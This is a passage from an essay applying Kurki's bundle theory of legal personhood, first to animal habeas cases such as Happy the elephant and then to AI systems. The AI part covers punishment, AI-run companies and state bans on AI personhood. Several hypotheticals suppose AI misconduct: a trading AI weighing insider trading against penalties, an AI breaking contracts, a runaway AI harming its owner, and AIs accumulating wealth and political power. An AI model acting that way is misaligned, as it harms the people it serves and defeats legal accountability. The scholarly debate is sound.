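| Standing in court | Partly: in habeas cases, through a representative |
| Victim status in criminal law | No |
| Capacity to suffer legal harm | Doubtful: habeas corpus ends a detention but does not compensate for it |
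| Legal competences | No |
| Legal responsibility | No |

Granting the petition would have given Happy parts of two incidents of legal personhood. That matters a great deal to an elephant who wants to leave an enclosure, but a newborn baby has far more, with all seven passive incidents. Under the Bundle Theory, the court could have granted the petition and correctly said that Happy was still not a legal person.

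The majority reasoned in much this way about companies. When the organisation pointed out that corporations are legal persons without being human, the judges replied that a corporation has no liberty for habeas corpus to protect, because nobody can hold it in custody. They therefore accepted that a legal person can lack the habeas right, but did not consider whether something could have that right without most of what makes up legal personhood.

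### Kurki on asking for personhood

Kurki discusses this litigation in his article "Legal Personhood and Animal Rights" (2021). The blog post *Kurki (2021) on Legal Personhood for Animals* (2023) summarises the article's practical worry that asking a court to declare an animal a legal person raises the stakes for judges, who are seldom willing to go far beyond precedent, especially when sweeping changes might follow. The Breheny majority's list of threatened industries, written a year after the article, seems to illustrate this worry.

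The worry connects with Kurki's complaint about how Wise understands personhood. If only persons can have rights, an animal must become a person before the law can give it any. The Nonhuman Rights Project's publicity encourages this view by saying that the organisation opposes a status quo in which all nonhuman animals are seen as "legal 'things' with no rights". But on the interest theory, animals already have some rights under welfare statutes, and they got them without a court declaring them persons.

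In 2019 Wise wrote that an entity with any legal right "is, by definition, a legal person", which supports Kurki's reading of him over Fasel's. He also wrote that someone can be a person with one right or with ten. On this definition, calling Happy a person commits a court to almost nothing beyond the right in question. But judges don't understand the word that way. The Breheny majority expressly refused to treat the case as one about a single right, and went on to discuss farms and laboratories. Kurki's vocabulary would at least have made clear that Wise and the judges were using "person" for very different amounts of legal protection.

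### Pet trusts

Wise's best evidence that some animals are already persons comes from the law of trusts. In a trust, one person (the trustee) manages property for the benefit of another (the beneficiary). New York courts used to treat trusts for animals as void, partly because an animal could not enforce one. In 1996, the state legislature allowed people to set them up for domestic animals or pets. Connecticut later passed a similar statute, which requires each trust to have a *trust protector*, whose only job is to act on the animal's behalf. The Nonhuman Rights Project sets up a trust for every animal it represents in the two states.

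Wise argues that these animals are persons because they are beneficiaries of trusts and only persons can be beneficiaries. But someone could equally conclude that the legislatures made an exception to that rule. The cases supporting the rule include one from 1883, more than a century before the New York statute.

Under the Bundle Theory, a pet can have the incidents of legal personhood that come with a trust and lack the rest, so the theory doesn't have to choose between calling it a person and calling it a thing. Wise mentions a New York court that refused to send a cat to a foster home because a cat is property. That ruling is consistent with a pet being the beneficiary of a trust if the incidents come separately.

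Pet trusts also show that a legislature can grant an incident to animals without first settling whether they are persons, and apparently without much alarm. But pet trusts were easy to grant partly because they take nothing from owners. A trust adds money for the animal's care, whereas a successful habeas petition takes the animal away from whoever has it. Even if the organisation asked for incidents one at a time and left personhood out of it, a zoo would fight a habeas petition just as hard.

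The lawyers may also be unable to avoid the word "person". Pennsylvania's habeas statute covers "any person, restrained of his liberty", and Hawaii's covers "persons". A petitioner who said that an elephant was not a person but had a right to liberty would give a court in either state an easy reason to dismiss the case. One solution would be to read "person", in the habeas statute alone, as shorthand for anyone with a liberty the writ can protect, much as Kurki reads "pedestrian" in Virginia's law on delivery robots. The Hawaii judges rejected a similar argument, that "person" in their statute was only a placeholder.

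### Rights before personhood

*Animal Rights Before Legal Personhood* (Prall 2025) notes that both dissenting judges in *Breheny* thought Happy had a right to liberty whether or not she was a legal person. Prall takes this as a sign that the Bundle Theory makes a difference in court, and blames a simplistic idea of personhood for at least part of the Nonhuman Rights Project's record of defeats.

The blame seems only partly deserved. If the majority had read Kurki, it could have dropped the argument about duties, and would have found it harder to treat having one right as having full legal personhood. But it would still have had its other reasons, which don't depend on a definition of legal personhood. It held that habeas corpus is for human beings, that transferring an animal is not releasing it, and that judges should not make a change of this size.

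Prall also argues that American law should recognise that all sentient animals have basic rights to bodily integrity, some degree of liberty, and probably life. Standing and other procedural incidents would protect these rights, and legal personhood might follow in time. The argument for these rights comes from moral philosophy, chiefly Martha Nussbaum's view that sentient animals are owed justice and the chance to flourish. Prall acknowledges that Kurki's theory does not address whether animals *should* have rights or be persons. Someone who thinks animals matter very little could accept the whole Bundle Theory without wanting to change the law.

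Prall also holds that an entity must have basic rights before it can be a legal person. That is hard to reconcile with Kurki's view that legal personhood is a cluster of incidents, none of which is necessary. Companies are legal persons even though they have no right to bodily integrity.

Basing rights on sentience instead of autonomy simplifies the moral argument, because the ability to suffer is easier to connect with having interests than the ability to plan is. But it also greatly enlarges the group of animals covered. Wise's argument covers chimpanzees, elephants and perhaps a few other species, while Prall's would cover fish, if they are sentient. Prall cites an estimate that fisheries catch about one to three trillion fish a year. Judges who worried in Happy's case about where to stop extending rights would worry far more about Prall's argument, even if nobody mentioned personhood.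 However, Prall says rights should fit each animal's situation, so a fish need not have the same rights as an elephant.

Others prefer a new category between person and property. Prall mentions the legal scholar Angela Fernandez's discussion of "quasi-persons", a status that courts might accept more readily than full personhood. If personhood comes in degrees, as Kurki thinks, the new label adds nothing to a list of the incidents an animal holds. It might still be useful in court, where a judge who rules for an elephant may need a name for its legal status.

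### Courts or legislatures

If animals can gain the incidents of legal personhood one at a time, legislatures are an obvious place to seek them. They could strengthen the rights that animals arguably have under welfare law and then let someone enforce those rights in the animal's name. They could decide whether animals are legal persons later, or never. Two of the three Hawaii appeals judges recommended that the Nonhuman Rights Project go to the legislature, and cited the state's existing laws against cruelty and inhumane confinement as proof that the legislature was willing to act.

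The organisation has called this kind of advice an "abdication of judicial duty". It argues that judges made the common law of habeas corpus, so they have the power and the responsibility to remedy an unjust captivity. Happy's case shows most clearly why it wants a fundamental right and not more welfare law. The organisation did not dispute that the Bronx Zoo complied with every statute and regulation on elephant care. Better rules might have given Happy a larger enclosure or more company, but the zoo could have followed them and still kept her for the rest of her life.

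This is a good objection to relying on welfare law, but not to Kurki's approach, because a strong right to liberty is one of the incidents of legal personhood and a legislature could grant it alone. It is unclear whether any legislature would, since farmers and zoos can lobby as well as litigate, and some American states have passed statutes that bar legal personhood for both animals and AI systems.

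## AI systems as legal persons: what it would mean and whether to allow it

Someone who proposes legal personhood for AI systems may want to protect them from harm, make them pay for the damage they cause, or let them trade in their own names. In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, a chapter of *A Theory of Legal Personhood*, Kurki (2019) separates these aims and works out which incidents of legal personhood each one requires. He wants to structure the debate, not to argue for or against AI personhood.

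So far, no AI system is a legal person. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, report that every jurisdiction that has ruled on the matter classes AI systems as objects. Saudi Arabia supposedly granted citizenship to a robot called Sophia in 2017, but it is unclear whether this had any legal effect, and Kurki regards it as a marketing stunt.

### Three contexts

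Kurki's *ultimate-value context* concerns whether an AI matters for its own sake, as a child does. If it does, we can owe it duties and it can hold claim-rights. The most important incident of legal personhood in this context is protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity, though others might follow. Such an AI could be a purely passive legal person, like an infant. An AI without ultimate value could be a legal person only through what it does, by bearing duties or running a legal platform (a named set of rights and duties, such as a company's).

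The *responsibility context* concerns whether an AI should itself answer for the harm it causes. The main incident is legal responsibility, but an AI that has to pay compensation must also be able to own property. The *commercial context* covers AI systems that buy, sell and invest. The relevant incidents here are special rights, ownership and legal competences. Kurki thinks that for most of these purposes it doesn't matter whether the AI really understands anything. If a supplier can rely on the AI to adjust its behaviour after signing a contract, contracting with the AI makes sense whether or not it experiences anything.

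Kurki argues that legal protection alone does not make something a legal person. He imagines a society that worries about cruelty to humanoid household robots because people think the robots feel pain. The legislature passes a Robot Welfare Act that forbids certain gratuitous acts of cruelty. On the interest theory, the robots hold rights under the Act if they have ultimate value. On the Orthodox View, they would then be legal persons as soon as the Act came into force. But people still own the robots, so they are in much the same position as a dog under an animal welfare statute. Kurki thinks they would probably become legal persons if nobody could own them and the law treated an attempt to shut one down as attempted homicide.

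Whether a Robot Welfare Act would give robots rights depends largely on whether they have ultimate value. The law professor Simon Chesterman suggests that laws against wantonly destroying social robots might protect human sensibilities rather than the robots' welfare (Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*). So a lawyer could not tell from the Act's wording whether the robots held any rights.

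### Punishing an AI

Kurki argues that punishing an AI may make sense as deterrence, even if it makes no sense as retribution. He is replying to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that if an autonomous weapon kills civilians, there may be nobody to hold responsible, because we cannot punish the weapon.

Kurki's example is a share-trading AI that considers insider trading and weighs the expected profit against the risk of a penalty, as a calculating human criminal would. If the illegal trade would earn $10 million and the AI puts the chance of getting caught at one in five, a fine of more than $50 million makes the expected penalty larger than the profit. A court cannot fine an AI that owns nothing, but it could threaten to disable the AI. Kurki points out that the threat can work even if the AI does not care about its own survival, as long as it recognises that it cannot achieve its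 goals once switched off.

An AI system might break the law because its programmer refused to make it always obey, and even one built to obey could misunderstand what the law requires. Kurki adds that breaking a contract is sometimes better for everyone. In his example, a small hotel gives away one family's room so that a party of twelve can take the whole place, and moves the family across the road at a 30 per cent discount. The creator of an AI might want it to be able to break contracts in such cases.

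This argument shows that punishing an AI is intelligible, which is mainly what Kurki set out to show. Whether punishment would be effective is an empirical question. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a commentary that favours keeping the option open, concedes that we need much more work to learn whether legal incentives would change an AI system's behaviour. If a system runs as thousands of copies, disabling one may not deter the rest. Penalties on owners also deter, because they affect how owners build and supervise their systems. Punishing the AI therefore adds most where no owner has real control.

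### From trading software to a company with no members

Writers on AI and commerce often offer three options: the AI is a tool, a representative of its owner, or a legal person. Kurki thinks this mixes up separate questions. In 2019 he proposed two scales instead, one for how separate the AI's legal platform is and one for how independently it can exercise legal competences. In 2023 he added a third scale, for responsibility.

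| Scale | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separateness | The AI has no legal platform of its own | The AI controls a platform that is partly separate from the owner's, and the owner can revoke it | The platform is completely separate, and nobody can revoke it |
| Independency of competences | The law treats the AI's transactions as the owner's | The AI makes contracts, but someone can, for example, cancel them afterwards | Nobody supervises the AI's transactions |
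| Independency of responsibility | The law treats the AI's acts as the owner's | The law holds the AI responsible in some cases | The law holds the AI responsible in virtually all cases |

Investment banks already use software that trades too fast for humans to approve each deal. The software trades in the bank's name and with the bank's money, and the bank is bound by every contract the software makes. On Kurki's analysis, this software is at the bottom of both 2019 scales. If the law treated it as the bank's representative instead, the bank could sometimes escape a contract that went beyond the software's authority.

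Now suppose the bank sets up a subsidiary and lets an AI run it. The subsidiary has its own money and debts, so the bank is not liable if the subsidiary fails. The bank might keep a board that can cancel large trades, or it might stay out of individual trades. Either way, it can close the subsidiary whenever it likes.

Kurki compares this to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that an owner allowed a slave to manage. The slave could do business with it, and the owner was liable to the slave's creditors only up to the fund's value. But everything the slave acquired belonged to the owner, who could take the fund back at will. Kurki concludes that the AI, like the slave, would use some incidents of legal personhood without being a legal person. The subsidiary is really an extension of the bank. The Orthodox View has trouble with this case because the AI has duties distinct from the bank's and can decide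 whether to sue a debtor, which is a right under the will theory.

The last arrangement comes from the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who argues that American law may already let an AI control a company that nobody owns. A contract can make legal obligations depend on almost anything, including the day's temperature or the output of an algorithm. The members of a limited liability company can agree to have no board and let an algorithm determine everything the company does. A founder who is the only member could set this up and then withdraw. The Uniform Limited Liability Company Act lets a company exist for up to 90 days without members, but Bayern reads this limit as a default rule that the founder can waive. The company could then continue indefinitely with the AI in charge.

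Kurki doesn't claim that this reading of American law is correct, but he agrees that an AI in this position would be a legal person. It differs from the AI running the bank's subsidiary in that nobody can end the arrangement, though it might be no cleverer and no freer in its daily trading. Kurki similarly argues that a child is a legal person in her own right because her parents may supervise what she does with her money but cannot simply merge her property with their own.

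The software may still belong to somebody, such as a developer who licenses it to the company. If the developer can withdraw the licence, the AI is less independent than the company's papers suggest. The scale for responsibility can also vary independently of the other two, since a legislature could hold the founder liable for harm the AI causes even after the founder has lost all power over its contracts.

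### Claim-rights without ultimate value

Kurki holds that an entity normally needs ultimate value to have claim-rights, and he assumes that Bayern's AI lacks it. So if a customer called Elisabeth has agreed to pay the company $5,000, it is unclear whom she owes.

Kurki gives the example of a foundation that exists to preserve an old manuscript. Its board members may not care about the manuscript, but as administrators they have an interest in doing their work without interference. This interest comes with the job and passes to whoever does it next. An AI that ran the foundation could have the same interest, and the claim-rights that go with it, because humans thought the manuscript worth preserving. If the foundation replaced the AI with a newer model, the old one could no longer hold those claim-rights.

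A business can work in the same way. Kurki imagines an unpopular property tycoon who wants to raise the value of his land in the Blackacre District. Everyone else there refuses to deal with him, so he founds AI Inc. to promote economic activity in the district, puts an AI in charge and gives up control by Bayern's method. Elisabeth then owes her $5,000 to AI Inc., not to the tycoon, who benefits only as much as any other landowner in the district.

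But suppose a programming error leads the AI to use the company in a way that harms the tycoon and everyone else. The AI then no longer serves any human project, which was the reason for thinking it could hold claim-rights. Kurki still thinks it would hold them for as long as the law recognised its contracts. No human administrator is left to whom Elisabeth could owe her contractual duty, so if the AI held no claim-rights, she would owe that duty to nobody, which he finds hard to make sense of. He therefore classes the runaway AI as a legal person, but adds that the legal system would probably be making a "moral error" by giving it the protections of that status.

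This seems to me the least convincing part of the chapter. Kurki denies claim-rights to rivers because they lack ultimate value, but he grants them to the runaway AI, which also lacks it, mainly because contract law would be puzzling otherwise. He could have called the AI a legal person because it bears duties and exercises competences, which his limits already allow, but then he would have had to accept that Elisabeth owes her money to no one.

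### The case for limited personhood

Others argue that some AI systems should become legal persons. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, a Google DeepMind paper, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a "flexible bundle of obligations" that societies confer to solve practical problems. They describe an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it then causes harm, the victims may have nobody to sue. Maritime law deals with a similar problem by letting people sue a ship when its owner is out of reach, and a court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could likewise seize an AI's money or "arrest" its software.

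The ship is a weaker precedent than it looks because, as Alexander and colleagues point out, an action against a ship gives a court authority over property whose owner is absent or unknown, without making the property a subject of the law. By the same reasoning, a court could seize an ownerless AI's funds while treating the AI as a thing. Personhood would have to add something more, most likely an incentive to obey the law, since an AI that can own property has something to lose by breaking it. AI Frontiers cites Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who have argued that giving advanced AI systems property and contract rights would help the law hold those systems accountable.

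*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes a more cautious, reversible arrangement. Each AI would operate through a company with a fixed purpose, inside a holding company that humans control. Brensing, who writes for the AGI Rights Project, calls this limited legal personhood. On Kurki's analysis, it looks more like a *peculium*, and the AI would not be a legal person.

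Several of these writers cite Kurki but leave out his limits on who can be a legal person. Leibo and colleagues say their position resembles his, but they want to design new bundles "without essences to constrain us". Brensing summarises the Bundle Theory as the view that personhood is a functional construct, without mentioning that holding claim-rights normally requires ultimate value. Even Chesterman, who opposes AI personhood for now, cites Kurki to support the claim that a state could give AI systems some kind of legal personality. Chesterman later writes that the law "can conjure persons at will", which is close to the Anything-Goes View that Kurki rejects.

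Leaving out the limits changes little for an AI that signs contracts and manages money, because Kurki would allow it to be a legal person anyway. It matters more for another of DeepMind's examples, an AI trained on a dead woman's diaries, messages and videos. Her great-grandchildren might see it as an ancestor and feel a duty to care for it. Leibo and colleagues compare it to the Whanganui River. If this AI has no experiences, Kurki could not accept it as a passive legal person, even if the family felt such a duty. He would presumably say that anyone with a duty to preserve it owes that duty to the family.

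### The case against

Chesterman holds that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to, and for now none should. The main worry is accountability. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for any damage they cause. But if a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which might own nothing. Chesterman cites *Of, for, and by the People*, a 2017 article by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, for this objection.

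Chesterman also thinks personhood is unnecessary. American law already recognises contracts that software makes on someone's behalf, and legislatures can require traceable code, strict oversight and financial security against harm. Chesterman sees no evidence that any current AI system is conscious, but would reconsider personhood based on moral worth if one showed sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability. Chesterman also dislikes arguments from the *peculium* because they rely on the law of slavery. This is a fair objection to anyone who offers the *peculium* as a model, but Kurki uses the comparison to explain why an AI-run subsidiary is not a legal person.

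Defenders of personhood can reply that the law could hold both the AI and its makers liable. Kurki notes that programmers and owners can be liable too, for instance if they deliberately create an AI that commits crimes, and that an AI could buy insurance, as Lawrence Solum suggested in 1992. The injured pedestrian would then probably get paid. But the insurance would pay whether or not the car was a legal person, so I find the case against personhood more convincing for any AI that has an owner. Ownerless systems are a harder problem, because a legislature could forbid people to create companies like Bayern's, but that would not help with a system whose owner dies or loses control of it.

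Legal personhood could also make a dangerous AI more dangerous. AI Frontiers warns that an AI with property rights might accumulate wealth and political power at everyone else's expense, and that if AI systems could vote, a company could produce voters by copying them. It favors banning particular rights, such as voting, rather than personhood as a whole. Thinking of legal personhood as a bundle makes such selective bans easier.

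### State laws against AI personhood

Some American states have nevertheless banned legal personhood for AI altogether. AI Frontiers counted four as of 1 September 2026: Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee. Legislators had introduced related bills in twelve states, and many of these share nearly identical wording, according to the forum post *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*. The earliest bills were mainly about nature and animals. Idaho's law denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment, and Utah's forbids government bodies to grant or recognise it. The sponsor of North Dakota's law was more concerned with AI, and told Bloomberg Law that "AI is going to be the future" (*US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures*, 2023).

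Tennessee's law may do less than the others. According to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), the bill that passed both chambers in April excluded AI from the definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person". A company isn't a natural person either, so this wording alone would not rule out giving AI a legal status like a company's.

More states may follow. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 (*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, The Regulatory Review, 2026). A Kentucky legislator's proposal would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026). An Ohio bill would declare that no AI system is conscious, but Trau reported in November that the state was unlikely to pass any AI regulation in 2026 (*Ohio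 likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, 2026).

The scope of these laws depends partly on what "personhood" means. AI Frontiers explains it as the ability to bear rights and responsibilities, which is the Orthodox View. On that reading, Idaho's ban would conflict with a Robot Welfare Act that gave robots even one right. Under the Bundle Theory there would be no conflict, because the robots would have rights without being persons. The Idaho legislature could settle the matter by amending its law, but a judge could not amend it. If someone sued on a robot's behalf to enforce such an Act, the judge would have to decide whether letting the case proceed meant recognising the robot as a person.

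The bans may also fail to cover Bayern's company. AI Frontiers notes that the bans do not address whether a non-person can run a corporation. Kurki would regard the AI running the company as a legal person, but a court might see only an ordinary company with an unusual operating agreement.

The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law, which covers animals as well as AI, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. The case was pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review. If the organisation wins, Utah's courts may regain the power to decide whether an AI system can be a legal person, even though the plaintiffs are concerned with animals.
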